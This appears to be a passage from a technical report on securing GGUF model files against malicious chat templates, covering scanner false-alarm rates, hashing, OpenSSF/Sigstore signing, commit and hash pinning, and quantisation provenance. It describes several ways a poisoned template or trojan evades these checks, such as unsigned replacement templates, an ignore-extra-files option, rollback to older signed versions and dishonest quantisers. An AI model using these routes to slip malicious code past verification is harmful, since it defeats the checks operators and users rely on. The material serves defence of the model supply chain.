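Malicious templates are so rare that even an accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless files. The November scan found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. At a hypothetical false-positive rate of 1%, a scanner that caught all five would also flag about 2,263 harmless repositories.

The scanner would raise 2,263 false alarms (1% of 226,305) and five true ones. Only one alarm in 454 would be real, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 190 hours. The next table repeats the calculation with lower assumed rates.

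| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 5 | 18% |

*c4nary*'s softer warnings, at 0.29%, would fall between the first two rows if they caught all five models. Hugging Face's 2024 string search shows the same effect with real data. Almost every alarm was false, even though the search wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the models that had templates.

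The count of five is uncertain because it leaves out research demonstrations and any attack the scan failed to recognise. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even if the true number were 50.

Strict scanning rules make more sense for an operator about to install one model than for a platform. The operator loses only a few minutes to a false alarm, but if Hugging Face put a warning on more than 2,000 harmless repositories, users would soon learn to ignore it. JFrog says the site's existing scanners already produce many false alarms.

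A platform can also greatly reduce the work by reviewing each distinct template once instead of every repository. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, a reviewer would have about 31 to read. Approving one of these by its hash would clear every repository with an exact copy.

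## Signing and pinning model files

A scan or review applies only to the file examined. To rely on the result later, an operator has to confirm that the server is loading the same file, and can do so by comparing hashes. Signatures and provenance records add evidence about who vouched for the file and how it was made, but none of this evidence shows that a chat template is harmless.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

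| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which somebody computed the hash | Whether that file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular identity or key vouched for the file | Whether the signer is honest and careful |
| Provenance | Who made the file, from what and by what process | Whether the ingredients and the process were safe |

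A model file can pass hash, signature and provenance checks and still be malicious. For example, a publisher could write a malicious template, add it to a GGUF file, sign the file and attach an accurate record of these steps.

An attacker who can replace a model file on a download site can often replace the hash listed beside it, but can't sign the new file as the original developer without that developer's key or account. Kalu and Davis argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) that signatures are needed when files pass through mirrors, company proxies or offline transfers, where the original site's security controls no longer apply.

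*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, adds signed claims about a model's properties. Its example is a test score, but a reviewer could also sign a statement that they had read a template and found nothing malicious. The review would give an operator who trusted the reviewer some evidence that the template was safe, and the signature would only show who did the review.

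### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of its software that April, in partnership with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The software usually works with Sigstore, a service that lets people sign files with an online account they already have. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a publisher signs a model as follows:

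1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the files and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which it can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them.
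5. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate in a separate file, and the publisher distributes it with the model.

To verify the model, the operator gives the tool the folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. The tool checks the signature, the identity and the log entry. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. If one byte of a template has changed, the hashes differ and verification fails.

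Publishers traditionally kept one signing key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign malicious files in their name. Sigstore's short-lived certificates remove the need for a long-lived key, so a thief would need access to the publisher's account instead. The log can't prevent a thief from signing files this way, but a publisher who monitors it can notice signatures they did not make. OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, which suit servers without internet access because checking a Sigstore identity normally requires a connection.

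*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working with any type of model. A GGUF file needs only one entry in the manifest. The file's hash covers the weights, the template and anything hidden after the last tensor, so changing only the template still breaks the signature.

Some hashing tools cover only part of a model file. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* hashes only the tensors, so that users can confirm the weights are intact after somebody has edited the metadata. A file with the original weights and a malicious template would therefore pass. An operator who wants to detect changes to the template needs a hash of the whole file.

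CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before the server loads it. A check at download alone would miss any later change to the file on disk.

### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These include models that other companies trained. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* checks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the operator still has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained them from Meta and prepared them properly.

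NVIDIA's inference containers automatically compare downloaded files with expected checksums, but operators have to verify the signature themselves. To do so, they find the right model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification tool. This verifies a separate copy of the model, while the running container relies on its own checksums.

IBM signs Granite models under a company identity, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each upload under the uploader's account and displayed the result. The signing software still carried an alpha label in October 2025, six months after its first stable release.

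Signature checking is further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) reported that enforcing signatures on models as servers download them was still a manual task. Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, can verify a model before its server starts. Red Hat includes the add-on in a commercial product. The add-on checks only the workloads that an operator has marked, and it doesn't control how the model reaches the server.

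Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running inference servers on Kubernetes. The component that downloads the model would verify its hash or signature and refuse to start the server if the check failed. It would also refuse if the signature was missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. The proposal was still under review in July.

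Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that hashing a model file adds very little time if it is done during the download. For a 140 GB model that took about 37 minutes to download, it added less than 0.1%. Reading the whole file again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or nearly 20 minutes. Verifying a signature takes some additional time, which Kliukovkin did not measure.

Operators who run llama.cpp, vLLM or SGLang directly can verify a model in a separate step before they start the server, but useful signatures are hard to find for most GGUF files on Hugging Face. Fogel and colleagues say that provenance guarantees for templates are largely absent there, and that no mechanism verifies that the template in a redistributed file matches the original.

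### Valid signatures on dangerous files

Mir2k could have signed both of its models with a new Google account. Verification would have succeeded because the files were the ones Mir2k meant to publish. A site that signed every upload automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype, would also have marked them as signed. Users could easily mistake that label for evidence that the files were safe.

A signature helps only if the operator has decided in advance whom to trust. The operator also needs to learn that signer's identity from somewhere other than the download page, where an attacker can name their own. CoSAI argues that signatures at least make publishers accountable, because users can stop trusting an identity that has made false claims. Losing that trust matters more to a company with a reputation than to an attacker who can open another account.

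Trusting an honest signer is not enough either. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could replace a model with an older version that the same developer signed, or with a different model. If the developer had since corrected a dangerous template, the older version would still contain the dangerous one and have a valid signature. The operator's rules should therefore specify the model and version as well as the signer.

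### Templates and code outside the signature

The chat template may be a separate file in the model folder, so a publisher can sign the weights without signing the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes this as common. Open model sites often treat templates and configuration files as interface code that people may edit after signing. The paper's attack worked against a setup that signed only some of the files. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

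OMS covers the whole folder by default, so verification fails if a file is added. But Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. With this option on, an attacker who can write to the folder could add a `chat_template.jinja` file beside a correctly signed model. If the server uses that file, it runs unsigned code even though verification succeeded. IBM's instructions use exceptions more safely, excluding only two named items that belong to the version-control software.

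A model's signature does not cover a replacement template that an operator loads when starting the server. It also does not cover a template that a distributor supplies separately, as with the Gemma 4 file that users received through Ollama. A hash check of that GGUF file would have passed even though the server used a different template. The operator should keep a separate hash or signature for any replacement template.

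When a model's `config.json` points to code in a second repository, as in an attack like CVE-2026-4372, a signature on the model covers that repository's name but not the Python package in it. Whoever controls the second repository could change the package later, and the model would still verify. The operator can prevent this by refusing outside code, or by copying it into the model folder and then signing the whole folder themselves.

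### Pinning to a commit or a hash

Pinning means telling a server to use one exact version of a model. It doesn't require a signature or cooperation from the publisher. Hugging Face stores each change to a repository as a commit with its own identifier, but a server that loads a model by name normally gets the latest version unless the operator specifies a commit. Specifying a branch name doesn't pin the model, because the publisher can move the branch to another commit.

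A commit pin relies on the site to return the right files. With a hash pin, the operator's own software checks the files, which protects against a compromised site or mirror. For a model in a folder, Kliukovkin proposes pinning the hash of the manifest, so that one value covers every file.

Pinning would have given at most partial protection against the attack of November 2026. An operator who pinned either Mir2k model on 25 November would have avoided the malicious template introduced the next day but kept the trojan, which Düzgün traced to the original uploads. An operator who first downloaded and pinned a model after that change would have had both the template and the trojan.

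A pin keeps a file as it was when the operator pinned it, including any malicious code, so it is most useful straight after a review. It also blocks the publisher's later fixes. When a new version comes out, the operator should read the changes to the template before moving the pin. Waiting a few days before adopting the new version might also help, because someone else may find an attack in that time. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models within two days of the template change, but an operator can't count on an attack being found that quickly.

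Pinning a commit should also stop the timing attack on Diffusers described earlier, as long as both of the library's requests use the pinned commit. It does not protect against code from another repository unless the operator pins that repository too.

### Carrying trust across quantisation

Quantisation produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature on the original model no longer applies. CoSAI says whoever transforms a model must sign the result. Its claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model holds only for distributors who pass on the developer's files unchanged, which a quantiser can't do.

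A quantiser's signature shows that the file came from that quantiser. Liu and Tsai stress that it doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the developer's model, because a dishonest quantiser can put a valid signature on an altered file.

Developers could avoid the problem by publishing and signing their own GGUF files. Their signature would then cover the file users actually run, including its template. But developers would have to make and maintain many more files. One publisher offers 23 quantised versions of a single small Qwen model. A valid signature also doesn't rule out defects. Liu and Tsai cite tests of 327 GGUF files that found unnoticed defects in official builds.

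Another approach is a signed record of how the quantiser made the file. Other software already uses a framework for this called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A SLSA provenance record identifies a build's source and the environment in which it ran, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. If the quantiser writes the record on their own computer, users have to trust the quantiser to record the build truthfully. A hosted build service can produce and sign the record itself, which makes it much harder to falsify. Sigstore has a separate project that generates such records for models on GitHub's and Google's build services.

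Liu and Tsai want records detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file. Independent groups would do this and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users would not have to. The record would contain:

- a hash of the full-precision model
- the quantisation settings for each tensor
- the calibration data, which measure how important each weight is
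- the software version, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, template and other metadata

Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular GGUF repositories. None recorded the compiler settings or processor, and only 19 named the version of llama.cpp. To find out how much this mattered, they tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they succeeded with one. After working out the settings for each tensor and one compiler setting, they could recreate the tensors of seven files exactly on an ordinary x86 processor.

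The compiler setting controls whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The difference can change how llama.cpp scales a block of weights, and therefore which bytes it stores. In the main experiment, rounding twice everywhere made the outputs of the two tested platforms match, with almost no effect on quality. A proposed change to llama.cpp would make this possible by default, but it was still waiting for approval in September 2026.

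The calibration data are a harder problem. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce them even from the same text and software version. Using their own calibration data changed 141 of the 335 tensors in one file, so publishers would have to distribute the exact data they used.

Exact rebuilding is a strong check on the weights, but it can miss a malicious template. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in these trials, because llama.cpp's quantisation tool writes local file paths into the metadata. A match would not have verified the template or revealed data added after the last tensor. A dishonest quantiser could also list a malicious template as an input in the signed record. Everyone who rebuilt the file from that record would then get the same malicious file.

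A record meant to protect users from malicious templates therefore has to link the template to the developer's original. This is much easier than linking the weights, because the operator can compare the two templates directly, as described earlier. A developer's signature would confirm that the copy used for comparison is genuine.

Build records for GGUF files are only starting to be used. Liu and Tsai describe one tool, ggufpacker, that records the inputs to quantisation and publishes signed evidence that different machines produced the same file. SLSA's format can include the calibration data and compiler settings but doesn't require them. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, would record hashes of the original model, the quantised file and the quantisation tool, but it has no official standing yet.
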